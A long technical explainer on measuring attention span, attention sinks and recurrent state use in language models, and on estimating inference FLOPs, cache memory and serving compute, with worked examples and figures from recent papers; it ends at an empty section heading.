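A small change in a model's design can greatly change its mean attention distance. In the baseline model of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Adding a gate that can shrink a head's output directly, without using the first token as a sink, reduced the average to 4.8%. If these shares held at position 100,000 and all other attention went to tokens about 500 back, the mean distance would be about 47,000 tokens in the baseline and 5,300 with the gate, even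 though both models would be using the same stretch of text.

Leaving out the first token doesn't remove every attention sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found others, with smaller weights, in the middle layers of models from 11 families. DeepSeek-V4 has a built-in parameter to absorb spare attention, but according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token can still receive a substantial share of attention. That paper suggests identifying sinks by a high attention weight combined with a small value vector. A high weight alone is not enough, because punctuation marks can also attract attention while carrying information from the words before them.

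A model can depend on its attention sinks even though they carry no content. If the first few tokens drop out of a sliding-window cache, perplexity can rise by orders of magnitude, and keeping just four of them brings it back down, as Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* But in Synk and colleagues' million-token test, a cache that held only sinks and recent tokens could not retrieve needles outside the recent window.

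### Attention weight and influence

A token's effect on a layer's output depends on its value vector as well as its weight. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine them in the formula

$$c_j = a_j\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\,\cos(o, v_j),$$

where $v_j$ is the token's value vector after the head's output weights, and $o$ is the output. The cosine is positive if the token pushes the output in the direction it ends up taking, and negative if it pushes against it. Over all tokens, the contributions add up to one.

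Suppose that, in the ten-token example, the values are single numbers: 1 for the first token, 50 for the token seven back and 10 for the rest. The output is then

$$0.40 \times 1 + 0.16 \times 50 + 0.44 \times 10 = 12.8.$$

The first token receives 40% of the attention but contributes 3% of the output (0.4 of 12.8). The token seven positions back receives 16% of the attention and contributes 63% of the output.

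Cunningham and Cirone tested which measure best identifies important tokens. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero and recorded the change in perplexity. Raw attention weights did worst in all four models they tested, and contribution weights did best. The texts had at most 512 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about distant context. They left out the sinks because deleting them does so much damage that it would have obscured the comparison.

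Even a contribution weight covers only one layer. Information from a distant token can reach the output through other tokens that have already absorbed it, and only an experiment that changes the distant text captures all of these routes. Barbero and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on Gemma 7B. They changed a single word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. They conclude that sinks keep a deep model from blending its tokens too much.

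### Averages over heads

Attention heads in the same model can attend over very different distances. If 31 heads have a mean distance of 50 tokens and one has a mean distance of 50,000, the average over all 32 is about 1,600, which is far from the value for any head. The long-distance head may be the one that retrieves the answer.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, measured entropy for each head in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In some heads it never rose above 0.00001, so nearly all the weight was on one token. In others it changed considerably across the text. A head could switch groups when the input changed, so researchers can't identify the far-reaching heads once and measure only those.

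Averages over layers have the same weakness. Rizwan and colleagues therefore report the layer with the strongest sink as well as the average. They also point out that published sink measurements stop at 128K tokens, an eighth of Kimi K3's window. Kimi K3's 69 recurrent layers have no softmax weights to measure.

### How much of a recurrent state is in use

A recurrent layer stores earlier context in a state of fixed size, but it may not use all of that state. In the memory tests in *Naju* (2026), state size alone did not explain which recurrent designs performed best. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how much of the state a layer uses.

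They write the layer's work as a matrix $T$, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the effect of input $j$ on output $i$. To measure the state at position $i$, they take only the block that links earlier inputs to the current and later outputs:

$$\text{ESS}_i = \text{rank}(H_i), \qquad H_i = T_{i:,\,:i-1}.$$

The rank is the number of independent rows in this block. It equals the smallest number of stored values from which a fixed linear layer could produce the same outputs. If $T$ depends on the input, as in most current designs, the rank is only a lower bound on the required state size.

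In the earlier worked example of a linear attention layer, the three tokens had the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the running total of keys times values had two numbers. Without the final division, a past token's effect on an output is the dot product of the query and that token's key.

| Next two queries | First row of $H$ | Second row of $H$ | Effective state size | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
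| (2, 0) and (0, 1) | 2, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 100% |
| (2, 0) and (1, 0) | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 50% |

In the second case, one row is twice the other. Both queries read only the first number in the state, so the layer could have discarded the second number without changing either output.

In a real layer, hardly any row is an exact multiple of another, so researchers use the singular values of $H$, which show how much each independent direction matters. They can count the values above a chosen threshold, or scale the values to sum to one and raise $e$ to their entropy, as with attention weights. With the second method, two equal singular values give an effective size of 2, while values of 9 and 1 give about 1.4. The calculation is slow for long texts because the time for a full decomposition grows with the cube of the length.

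Parnichkun and colleagues trained small models to memorize key-value pairs and return the value for each key. Across many models and difficulty levels, accuracy correlated much more strongly with effective state size per pair than with capacity per pair. Some models failed because their state was full, which only a larger state can fix. Others had enough capacity but did not learn to use it during training. This happened with 128 pairs in two designs whose state fades over time.

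A model can use a high share of its state capacity and still perform poorly. Plain linear attention used more of its state than the two fading designs, but it is known to perform poorly on language. Parnichkun and colleagues attribute this to its inability to clear the state when the subject changes. In Falcon Mamba 7B, an open recurrent model, the effective state size dropped at tokens that mark the end of a passage, which may mean that the state was being cleared for the next one.

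They then trained four one-billion-parameter models on the same data. Softmax attention adjusted its effective state size most at such boundaries, the two fading designs adjusted theirs less, and plain linear attention did not adjust at all. Softmax attention and the fading designs had similar overall perplexity, but they differed clearly on tokens that required recalling a word pair from earlier in the text, where the models that adjusted their state size more did better.

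## Which measure best estimates inference compute?

When estimating a token's FLOPs, the mean attention span is the right length to use in the formula's attention term, because each layer's attention arithmetic is proportional to the number of entries it processes. The other candidates are the maximum context window, the largest span in any layer, a span derived from attention weights, and the effective context length. Memory needs a separate measure, since a machine often stores entries that it isn't currently processing.

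### Why the mean span is exact

With $c_\ell$ for a layer's FLOPs per entry and $s_\ell(t)$ for its span, as before, the mean attention span is

$$\bar s(t) = \frac{\sum_\ell c_\ell\, s_\ell(t)}{\sum_\ell c_\ell}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $\sum_\ell c_\ell$ gives back the attention term, so

$$C(t) \approx 2N + \Big(\sum_\ell c_\ell\Big)\,\bar s(t).$$

This step is exact. If all $L$ layers have the same attention width $w$, the bracket is $4Lw$ and the mean is a plain average.

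Averaging the spans across layers works because the attention compute per token is linear in the span. The four layers of the toy model, with spans of 20, 20, 20 and 400, process 460 entries per token, the same as four layers that each have the mean span of 115. If compute grew with the square of the span, the uneven layers would take about three times as much compute as four layers with the mean span. Papers often call attention quadratic, as *Flux Attention* (2026) does, but that refers to the total compute over a whole input.

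The maximum window $W$ is only an upper bound on a layer's attention span, because $s_\ell(t) \le t \le W$. It is close to the true span only when a dense model processes the last tokens of a full window. The largest span across layers is a tighter bound, but in a hybrid model a single full-attention layer makes it equal to the position $t$.

### Learned spans

In *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) tested how far the mean span could fall below the limit. Every head in an ordinary Transformer has the same span and takes the same compute, but they had noticed that some heads attend only to recent text while others attend to the whole span. They therefore let each head learn its own span during training.

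Each head has an adjustable number $z$ between zero and a limit $S$. The head multiplies the weight of a token at distance $x$ by

$$m_z(x) = \min\left[\max\left[\frac{R+z-x}{R},\,0\right],\,1\right],$$

with $R = 32$, and rescales the weights to sum to one. If $z$ is 100, tokens up to 100 back keep their full weight, a token 116 back keeps half, and tokens 132 or more back get zero, so the head can skip them. The training loss includes a penalty proportional to the spans. A head therefore keeps a long span only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty.

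The models predicted text one character at a time. With a limit of 8,192 characters, the 12-layer model learned an average span of 314, less than 4% of the limit. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared their models with fixed-span models by Al-Rfou and colleagues and with Transformer-XL, which stores its results for earlier text. The table gives their figures for text8, a collection of 100 million characters. Fewer bits per character mean better predictions.

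| Model | Layers | Average span | Parameters | FLOPs per prediction | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Rfou, fixed span | 12 | 512 | 44 million | 22 billion | 1.18 |
| Adaptive span | 12 | 314 | 38 million | 42 million | 1.11 |
| Al-Rfou, fixed span | 64 | 512 | 235 million | 120 billion | 1.13 |
| Transformer-XL | 24 | 3,800 | 277 million | 438 million | 1.08 |
| Adaptive span | 24 | 245 | 209 million | 179 million | 1.07 |

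Little of the 500-fold difference between the two 12-layer models comes from attention span. The 22 billion FLOPs are about 44 million times 512, which is what the model would need if it processed all 512 characters again for every prediction. Transformer-XL is a fairer comparison. The large adaptive model needed 59% fewer FLOPs than Transformer-XL, but it also had a quarter fewer parameters.

The cleanest comparison is between the small adaptive model and the same model with a fixed span. Sukhbaatar and colleagues report up to 70% fewer FLOPs for the adaptive version. One can reproduce this figure from the model's dimensions by counting a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, as the paper appears to do. Applying the weights takes 37.7 million operations, and each entry of mean span adds 2 × 12 × 512, or 12,288.

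| Span | Attention (million) | Total (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8,192 | 100.7 | 138.4 |
| Mean of 314 | 3.9 | 41.6 |

The second total matches the published 42 million, and the saving is 70%. The mean alone is therefore enough to predict the FLOPs, even though the individual spans vary enormously. In a version with a limit of 4,096, all heads in the lowest five layers had spans of about 32, while a few in the upper layers exceeded several thousand. (The published count for the large adaptive model is harder to explain, because 179 million operations is less than one per parameter.)

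The average of 314 also depends on the training settings. Sukhbaatar and colleagues cut the span penalty to a quarter of its previous value when the limit was 8,192, because no span was growing beyond 4,000. In another variant, each head recalculated its span for every character, and spans grew at the beginnings of words, so the mean span depends on the text as well as the position.

Attention in the small model took 26 times less arithmetic than with a fixed span of 8,192, but total arithmetic fell only by a factor of 3.3 because the model still had to apply its weights to every character. The total saving is smaller with short inputs. *EdgeBERT* (2020) applied learned spans to ALBERT, a small language model with 12 attention heads, for sentences of at most 128 tokens. Seven or eight of the heads could be switched off with minimal loss of accuracy, but total FLOPs fell only by factors of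 1.18 to 1.22.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues note that the longest span in a layer determines how much memory the layer needs, because all heads in a layer of their model attend to the same stored vectors. Software often computes all heads of a layer together for speed, and then the longest span also determines the FLOPs. If seven heads in a layer have a span of 32 and the eighth has a span of 4,000, the mean is 528, but the layer has to store 4,000 entries. Computing the heads together would also take about 7.6 times as many FLOPs as an estimate based on the mean.

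Learned attention spans made longer contexts practical. The largest fixed span that fit in memory during training without splitting batches was 2,048, and it took about 550 milliseconds per batch. A model with learned spans limited to 8,192 also fit and took about the same time.

### A 70-billion-parameter hybrid

A hypothetical model shows how large the errors become at current scales. It has the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, but 60 of its 80 layers have a sliding window of 1,024 tokens. The other 20 attend to the full context. At position 131,072 the mean span is

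$$\frac{60 \times 1{,}024 + 20 \times 131{,}072}{80} = 33{,}536.$$

Attention takes 2.62 million FLOPs across the 80 layers for each entry in the mean span, or 88 billion altogether. The weights take another 141 billion, which brings the total to about 2.3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. Using the maximum window as the span would give 4.85 × 10¹¹, which is the figure for the dense Llama model and 2.1 times the correct value.

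At position 8,000, the mean span is 2,768 and the total is 148 billion FLOPs. Using the window still gives 485 billion, so the overestimate grows to 3.3-fold. The next table shows the result of the same formula for each candidate measure. The effective lengths are borrowed from Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 64K on RULER and 2K on NoLiMa. The value for attention weights is 1% of the position, the share of entries that Synk and colleagues considered sufficient to preserve most of a model's performance.

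| Length used in the formula | Billion FLOPs at position 8,000 | Billion FLOPs at position 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attention span (correct) | 148 | 229 |
| Maximum window | 485 | 485 |
| Largest span in a layer | 162 | 485 |
| Effective length on RULER | 313 | 313 |
| Effective length on NoLiMa | 146 | 146 |
| Entries with most of the attention | 141 | 145 |

An estimate of inference compute based on NoLiMa's effective length is within about 1% of the correct value at position 8,000, but this is a coincidence. At the end of the window, an estimate based on the same length is 36% too low. An estimate based on the largest span is only 9% too high at position 8,000, because attention is still a small part of the total compute there.

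To estimate compute for a whole input, the mean span in the formula must be averaged over all the tokens. If the hybrid processes 131,072 input tokens, the average span is about 65,500 in the full-attention layers and 1,020 in the windowed layers. The mean across all layers is about 17,150, and the average input token takes 186 billion FLOPs, compared with 229 billion for the last token.

### The cost of tokens that hardly matter

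Effective context length fails as an estimate of inference compute because a dense model uses as many FLOPs to process an irrelevant token as to process the one that contains the answer.

Models often compute attention over tokens that hardly affect the result. *HyLRA* (2026) examined DeepSeek-R1, which uses dense attention, and found layers that hardly depend on most of their input. In layer 7, keeping only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens produced a normalized output error of 0.016, though other layers were more sensitive. *Flux Attention* similarly found that some heads retrieve information from the whole context, while a substantial group tolerates truncation.

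The technical report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, compares compute and performance more directly. StepFun trained four versions of a 30-billion-parameter model with different arrangements of full attention and 512-token windows. It estimated each version's attention FLOPs for contexts of 64K and 256K tokens, averaged the two estimates, and scaled the averages so that the lowest was 1.

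| Layers with full attention | Attention FLOPs in decoding | Long-context score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.68 | 28.8 |
| Every second layer | 1.58 | 29.6 |
| Every fourth layer | 1.00 | 27.5 |
| Every fourth layer, with 50% more heads in windowed layers | 1.01 | 28.2 |

The version with full attention in every layer used 2.7 times as much attention compute as the last version and scored only 0.6 points higher. The best-scoring version used 1.6 times the minimum attention compute. Differences of about a point may be noise, but either way the scores would be useless for inferring the FLOPs.

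Effective context length could still be an indirect clue to inference compute if people avoid sending a model more text than it can handle. But it would then be a proxy for the lengths of actual requests, which the operator can record.

Attention weights don't help estimate compute in a dense model either. They matter only when the software uses them, or a prediction of them, to skip entries. In *Self-Selected Attention Span for Accelerating Large Language Model Inference*, Jin, Yazar and colleagues (2024) trained a version of LLaMA-7B to write down, before each new step of an arithmetic problem, which earlier steps it needed. In the three runs they analyzed, the model ignored 47.3% of the earlier tokens on average, and the method generated text up to 28% faster.

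The gain depended on where the ignored tokens were, because Jin and colleagues' program skips a block of tokens only if all of them are ignored. In a separate test, the researchers ignored half of the context. Attention ran at 0.97 times the speed of the standard version when the ignored tokens came in runs of 32, and at 1.6 times when they came in runs of 128. The ignored tokens also had to stay in memory, because a later step might use them.

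A short nominal span may not reduce FLOPs. In *Asymmetric Attention Heads*, Zhao (2026) assigned each head a window of 512 to 4,096 tokens in a model with a context of 4,096. The average window was 25 to 36% of the context in the three main versions. But in measurements with hardware counters, versions that ran on FlashAttention, a widely used attention program, performed about 1.6 times as many floating-point operations as full attention. Later versions came closer to full attention but never fell below it. The mean span therefore predicts FLOPs only if it counts every entry the software processes, including any that it computes and then discards.

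### Layers with unequal costs

A plain average over layers is wrong when an entry takes more compute in some layers than in others. In Gemma 4 31B, according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, every layer has 32 query heads, but each head has 256 dimensions in the 50 windowed layers and 512 in the 10 full-attention layers. An entry therefore takes twice as many FLOPs in a full-attention layer as in a windowed one.

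The order is reversed for memory. An entry takes 16,384 bytes in a windowed layer, which has 16 key-value heads, and 8,192 bytes in a full-attention layer, which has only four. This leads to three different averages at position 100,000.

| Average over Gemma 4 31B's layers | Mean span |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 17,520 |
| Weighted by FLOPs per entry | 29,303 |
| Weighted by bytes per entry | 10,022 |

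The unweighted figure would underestimate attention FLOPs by 40% and overestimate the cache by 75%.

In Step 3.5 Flash, by contrast, the unweighted mean is too high. The model's 33 windowed layers have 96 query heads each, and its 12 full-attention layers have 64 each. If all heads are the same size, the mean attention span at position 131,072 is 35,328 tokens unweighted and 25,987 tokens weighted by query heads. Multiplying the unweighted mean by the model's total attention width would overestimate attention FLOPs by 36%.

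Comparisons between models must also account for width, since two models can have the same span and number of parameters but different numbers of heads. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (Bian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different shapes with the same number of parameters. Models with fewer heads and longer token vectors generated text faster, partly because they needed fewer FLOPs and partly because their caches were smaller. Such differences can outweigh model size. In the paper's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B was faster than Qwen3-0.6B, which has the same number of layers and less than half the parameters.

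### Selectors and fixed-size states

In sparse attention, the published span leaves out the selector's work. One can correct for this by converting its scores into equivalent entries:

$$\tilde s_\ell(t) = s_\ell(t) + \frac{c^{\text{sel}}_\ell}{c_\ell}\,u_\ell(t),$$

where $u_\ell(t)$ is the number of tokens that the selector scores and $c^{\text{sel}}_\ell$ is the cost of one score. In DeepSeek-V3.2 a score takes a sixteenth as many FLOPs as attending to an entry. At position 131,072, the corrected span is 2,048 + 131,072/16, or 10,240. Using 2,048 would give 107 billion FLOPs for the token instead of 238 billion.

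Measured times confirm that the correction matters. *Multi-layer Indexer* (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) timed the parts of one V3.2 layer separately on an H100 and found that the selector's scan took two thirds of the attention time at 128K tokens. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the selector takes up to 90% of a layer's time at 1,024K tokens. The selector's share of attention FLOPs is 80% at 128K tokens and 97% at 1,024K. Its share of time may be lower because it works with 8-bit numbers.

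Models with the same published attention span can also differ greatly in how much compute their selectors use. Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 both use DeepSeek's sparse attention, but GLM-5.2 runs a selector only in every fourth layer.

Models with the same FLOP count can run at different speeds. Dilbaz and colleagues had each V3.2 layer use the previous layer's selection, so that its own selector could run at the same time as its attention. Every selector still scored every token, but the model generated text 25% faster at 128K tokens. On long-context tests, it scored within a few points of methods that reuse selections without this overlap.

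Recurrent layers have no span, but they should still count in the average, with their fixed compute converted into an equivalent number of entries (about 56 per layer in Kimi K3). At position one million, K3's mean span is about 258,000 over all 93 layers but one million over the 24 full-attention layers alone. Multiplying the one-million figure by the attention width of all 93 layers would overestimate attention FLOPs almost fourfold.

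### Averages over many requests

A model's mean span at one position isn't enough to estimate a service's compute, because requests differ in length. The average request length isn't enough either. Suppose a service running Llama 3.1 70B receives 99 inputs of 1,000 tokens and one of 101,000. The average input has 2,000 tokens, so an estimate based on it would use an average position of about 1,000 and give 144 billion FLOPs per token. But the long input contains about half of the tokens, and most of those have tens of thousands of tokens before them. The actual average position is 25,750, and the average input token takes 209 billion FLOPs.

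*The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) studied several kinds of multi-turn conversation and found that the median context grew roughly linearly with the number of turns. The starting length, which includes system instructions and loaded documents, and the growth rate both differed widely between workloads. Neither the starting length nor the typical number of turns was enough to predict the memory a service would need.

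Ratios between designs also change when one averages over positions. Zhao's coverage measure divides the window by the full context, so a window of 1,024 in a context of 4,096 counts as 25%. This is correct for the last token. Over a whole input, however, the windowed layer processes 44% as many pairs of tokens as a full-attention layer, because the first 1,024 tokens have the same span in both. (Zhao notes that the measure doesn't count exact pairs.)

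### Memory stored and memory read

A request's memory use depends on the number of cache entries kept and the bytes per entry. In *Cache Me If You Can*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025) call an entry active if the current step uses it, inactive if it is stored but not used in that step, and evicted if it has been permanently deleted. FLOPs depend on the active entries, while memory depends on both the active and inactive ones.

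When its window is full, the 70-billion-parameter hybrid has 2.68 million active cache entries across all layers. At 4,096 bytes each, they take 11 GB. If the software also keeps entries that have left the sliding windows, the cache grows to 43 GB, as in the dense model, while the FLOPs stay the same. In this model, the mean span predicts the cache size only if the software evicts old entries.

Sparse attention always reads less memory than it occupies once the context exceeds the selection limit. Bhaskar and colleagues accordingly list fewer memory reads as an advantage of such methods, with no reduction in the memory they occupy.

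The KV footprint compares methods over a whole request. It is the sum of the cache entries retained at each step, divided by the same sum for full attention. For eight tokens, full attention retains 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 entries. A method that evicts some entries early and retains a total of 26 has a footprint of 72%. A method with a low footprint can still have a high peak cache size. Several methods wait until after prefill to delete entries that received little attention, and by then the cache has already reached the full size of the input.

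Bhaskar and colleagues define the critical KV footprint as the smallest KV footprint at which a method keeps at least 90% of its full-attention score on a task. Unlike effective context length, this measure connects performance to a resource, because the researchers fix the required score and vary the memory.

The relevant figure for decoding speed is the memory read at each step, which is the number of active cache entries times their size, plus any selector keys and the model's weights. Singh notes that shrinking the cache barely speeds up decoding at short contexts.

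### The best measure for each purpose

| Purpose | Best measure | Other information needed |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs for one token | Mean attention span at its position, weighted by FLOPs per entry and including selectors and fixed-size states | Active parameters, attention width of each layer |
| FLOPs for a request or a service | The same mean, averaged over every token processed | Distribution of input and output lengths |
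| Upper bound on FLOPs per token | Maximum context window | Active parameters, attention width, selector costs |
| Memory that a request fills | Entries retained, times bytes per entry | Key-value heads, number format, eviction rules |
| Largest cache a request could need | Entries retained at the maximum window, times bytes per entry | The same |
| Memory read per decoding step | Active entries, times bytes per entry | Selector keys, size of the weights, number of requests served together |
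| Which parts of a text affect the output | Tests that remove or replace text, supported by attention weights | Task and type of text |
| Length at which answers remain reliable | Effective context length | Test and pass mark |

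## How does compute in a running service differ from the formula?

The formula gives the FLOPs for each token that a model processes, but a running service may process the same token many times. Its chips may also perform operations that the model's design doesn't require. An estimate for a service must therefore account for request length, how much earlier work the service reuses and the operations its software executes.

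### An agent session of 50 turns

Prompt caching can change the total compute more than anything else. The service keeps the KV cache of an earlier input and reuses it when a later input begins with the same tokens. The match has to start at the first token because, from the second layer on, a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it.

Coding agents benefit most from caching. An agent is a program that lets a language model call tools, such as a command line, and sends the results back to the model. Each turn's input contains the entire previous exchange plus the latest result. Suppose an agent running on Llama 3.1 70B adds 2,000 tokens per turn for 50 turns, all counted as input for simplicity. The inputs grow from 2,000 to 100,000 tokens and total 2.55 million. With full caching, the model processes each of the 100,000 tokens only once.

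| | Input tokens processed | FLOPs for weights | FLOPs for attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 2,550,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Full caching | 100,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |

The session takes about 21 times as many FLOPs without caching, although the final context length is 100,000 tokens in both cases. Yet the mean attention span is lower without caching, at about 34,000 tokens compared with 50,000, because the uncached service repeatedly processes the early tokens, which have short attention spans. Comparing the two sessions by mean attention span alone would therefore give the wrong order.

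New tokens still attend to the cached ones, so the last 2,000 tokens take 2.8 times as many FLOPs as the first 2,000.

If the service loses the cache once, the added compute depends on when this happens. Reprocessing the earlier text before turn 10 adds 11% to the session's total, but doing so before turn 50 adds 97%.

### How long real requests are

The 50-turn example is close to real agent use. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis built from 393 of its own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used serving program, these sessions have a median of 43 turns, and more than 96% of their input tokens can come from a cache. The share in the example is also 96% over all 50 turns. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that the cached share rises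 as a session goes on. In the example, it rises from 50% at turn 2 to 90% at turn 10 and 98% at turn 50.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 357,000 model calls from 43 developers who used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex in their daily work. The median call had 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens.

General traffic has much shorter requests. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published records of 6.12 billion requests to over 9,000 models on one inference platform, from April 2025 to April 2026. Dividing the token totals by the number of requests gives an average of about 5,850 input and 412 output tokens. *DualMap* (2026) uses two smaller samples for its tests, both from Mooncake, the system that serves Moonshot AI's Kimi models.

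| Source of requests | Input tokens | Output tokens | Share of input from cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| General platform (Nixon and colleagues) | 5,850 (mean) | 412 (mean) | near 0 or near 100% for most requests |
| Chat (*DualMap*) | 12,035 (mean) | 343 (mean) | 40% |
| Tools and agents (*DualMap*) | 8,596 (mean) | 182 (mean) | 59% |
| Coding agents (Zhu and colleagues) | about 120,000 (median) | 214 (median) | 95.7% |
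| Coding agents (Quilici and colleagues) | 142,000 (median) | 444 (median) | above 96% possible |

The two sets of coding sessions come from small groups of heavy users, so they may not represent coding agents in general. Input lengths also vary greatly within each source. When Quilici and colleagues replayed their sessions on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median input was 88,000 tokens, but 1% of requests had more than 675,000.

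These figures can go out of date quickly. On the general platform, the median output length fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100 within the year, and newer users typically sent longer inputs than earlier ones.

### Why services process the same text again

A service can repeat a lot of work even when its hit rate, the share of input tokens that come from the cache, is high. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the hit rate was 95.7%, but only 19% of the remaining tokens, which the services had to process, were new text from users and tools. The services therefore prefilled 5.3 times as many tokens as they would have with a cache that never lost anything. (The paper's introduction puts the excess at 3.8 times.) A perfect cache would have had a hit rate of about 99%, so a difference of less than four percentage points accounts for most of the prefill.

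Most of these misses happened when users paused. Misses began after about five minutes without activity, and after an hour nearly every request missed. Storing caches for longer would reduce the compute but take up more memory. Zhu and colleagues calculated that keeping caches for up to an hour instead of one minute would cut prefill from 18.9 to 1.8 times the minimum, but would raise the cache memory needed for waiting sessions from 0.74 to about five times that of active ones.

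A service may also process its own output twice. Decoding already produces keys and values for each output token, but the token counts suggest that Claude models and GPT-5.5 usually prefill the previous answer again on the next turn. Zhu and colleagues suspect that separate chips handle prefill and decoding, and that the decoding chips discard the new keys and values instead of sending them back to the prefill chips.

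Caches also fail when a service runs out of memory. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with two H100 chips. With at most 15 agents at once, 98.85% of input tokens came from the cache. With 20, only 16.78% did, so the share the model had to process rose from about 1% to 83%. Each request slowed from 30 to 17 tokens per second.

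The way a service distributes requests can have a similar effect. In one of Quilici and colleagues' test setups, four groups of chips each kept a separate cache, and a session that moved to a different group had to rebuild its cache there. The cache hit rate was 28.8%, although 96.0% was possible.

Caching needs extra care in hybrid models because some of their layers discard old entries. To resume from an earlier point, a sliding-window layer needs the entries that were in its window at that point, and a recurrent layer needs a copy of its state. ATOM, a serving program from the chip maker AMD, at first threw away nine out of ten cache matches because the window entries were missing. Saving those entries raised the hit rate from 5.6% to 96.45% with the same model, attention spans and requests.

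When a cache no longer fits on the chip, a service can store it in ordinary computer memory and reload it later instead of recomputing it. Quilici and colleagues report that reloading a 32,000-token cache takes about 0.32 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds to recompute it. Reloading uses almost no FLOPs, but it adds memory traffic.

### Padding, duplicated work and rejected drafts

Chips work most efficiently on blocks of fixed size, so software sometimes pads shorter inputs with dummy tokens. If it pads three inputs of 1,000 tokens to match a fourth of 5,000, the model processes 20,000 tokens instead of 8,000. Modern serving programs mostly avoid this by packing tokens from different requests together, although individual operations can still include some padding.

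Software can also compute attention for entries and then discard the results, as DeepSeek's does for short inputs. Splitting a model across several chips can duplicate work too. According to vLLM, if the chips divide up DeepSeek-V4's attention heads, each chip runs the entire selector and repeats the compression of cache entries. With V4-Pro's dimensions and eight chips, the repeated selector alone raises the total for a token at position 100,000 from about 127 billion to 213 billion FLOPs. At position one million, it raises the total from 295 billion to about 1.2 trillion, almost four times the design figure. vLLM avoids this in most V4 setups by giving each chip its own requests, so the same model can need very different amounts of compute in two deployments.

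Speculative decoding can save chip time, but the large model uses more FLOPs per output token because it also processes draft tokens that it then rejects. Suppose a small model drafts four tokens, and the large model accepts each with 80% probability if it has accepted the previous ones. One pass yields 3.4 tokens on average, including one that the large model supplies itself. But the large model processes five positions, so it uses about 1.5 times as many FLOPs per output token as in ordinary decoding. If the acceptance rate falls to 40%, this rises to three times.

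The share of draft tokens that the large model accepts depends on the text. To protect privacy, Quilici and colleagues replaced the original text of their sessions with artificial text, on which the large model may accept an unusual number of draft tokens. A benchmark could then reproduce the lengths and timing of real requests and still give the wrong amount of computation. The researchers therefore worked with developers of serving programs to let testers fix the number of accepted tokens.

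### Counting operations on the chips

A provider can measure how many operations a chip actually performs with hardware counters, which record the floating-point instructions it executes. The count includes operations on padding, discarded entries and rejected drafts, but doesn't identify them. The provider also has to count 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit operations separately to compare the result with a figure that weights them differently.

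*Position* (2026), a paper on the energy cost of inference, uses Nvidia's activity counters to estimate how well a service schedules its work. These counters record the share of time that a chip's processing units have work assigned. They are unsuitable for measuring compute because a unit waiting for data from memory still counts as active, so the reading can be high while the chip performs few operations.

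Profiling shows where the time and operations go. The provider records each step for a sample of requests and scales the results up to the full traffic. Yuan and colleagues, for example, labelled every request with the agent that sent it, so they could match prefill and decoding time to individual turns. The sample needs a realistic mix of request lengths. In one profile that Quilici and colleagues describe, a decoding step took 9.8 milliseconds longer when requests of different lengths ran together. Attention accounted for 8.4 milliseconds of the increase, because the short requests had to wait for the longest ones.

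Throughput figures are less informative. SemiAnalysis notes that two runs can have almost the same throughput while one steadily reuses its cache and the other keeps deleting and recomputing it. Some figures also count cached tokens. vLLM reports 83,000 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the *AgentX* sessions. If 96% of the input came from the cache, the chip processed fewer than 4,000 tokens per second, so multiplying 83,000 by the FLOPs per token would overestimate the compute more than twentyfold.

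Providers can also work backwards from chip-hours:

$$\text{FLOPs} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOPs per second} \times \text{share of peak achieved}.$$

The European Commission's hardware formula has the same form. Eight H100 chips running for an hour at 40% of their peak throughput would perform about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The last two factors can both introduce large errors. *Position* lists the H100's 16-bit peak as 1,979 trillion FLOPs per second, twice the value Singh uses. The higher value applies only when half of the weights are zeros in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them, and most models don't have that pattern.

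The same paper gives a typical utilisation of 0.3 to 0.7. This covers losses from queues, scheduling and uneven demand, after a separate deduction for time lost to memory, so it is not the share of peak. In the earlier example of Llama 3.1 70B generating a token at the end of its window, the chip achieved only about 0.9% of its peak because it was waiting for memory. Using 0.5 in the formula for that example would overestimate the operations by a factor of more than 50.

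### Why chip time and FLOPs diverge

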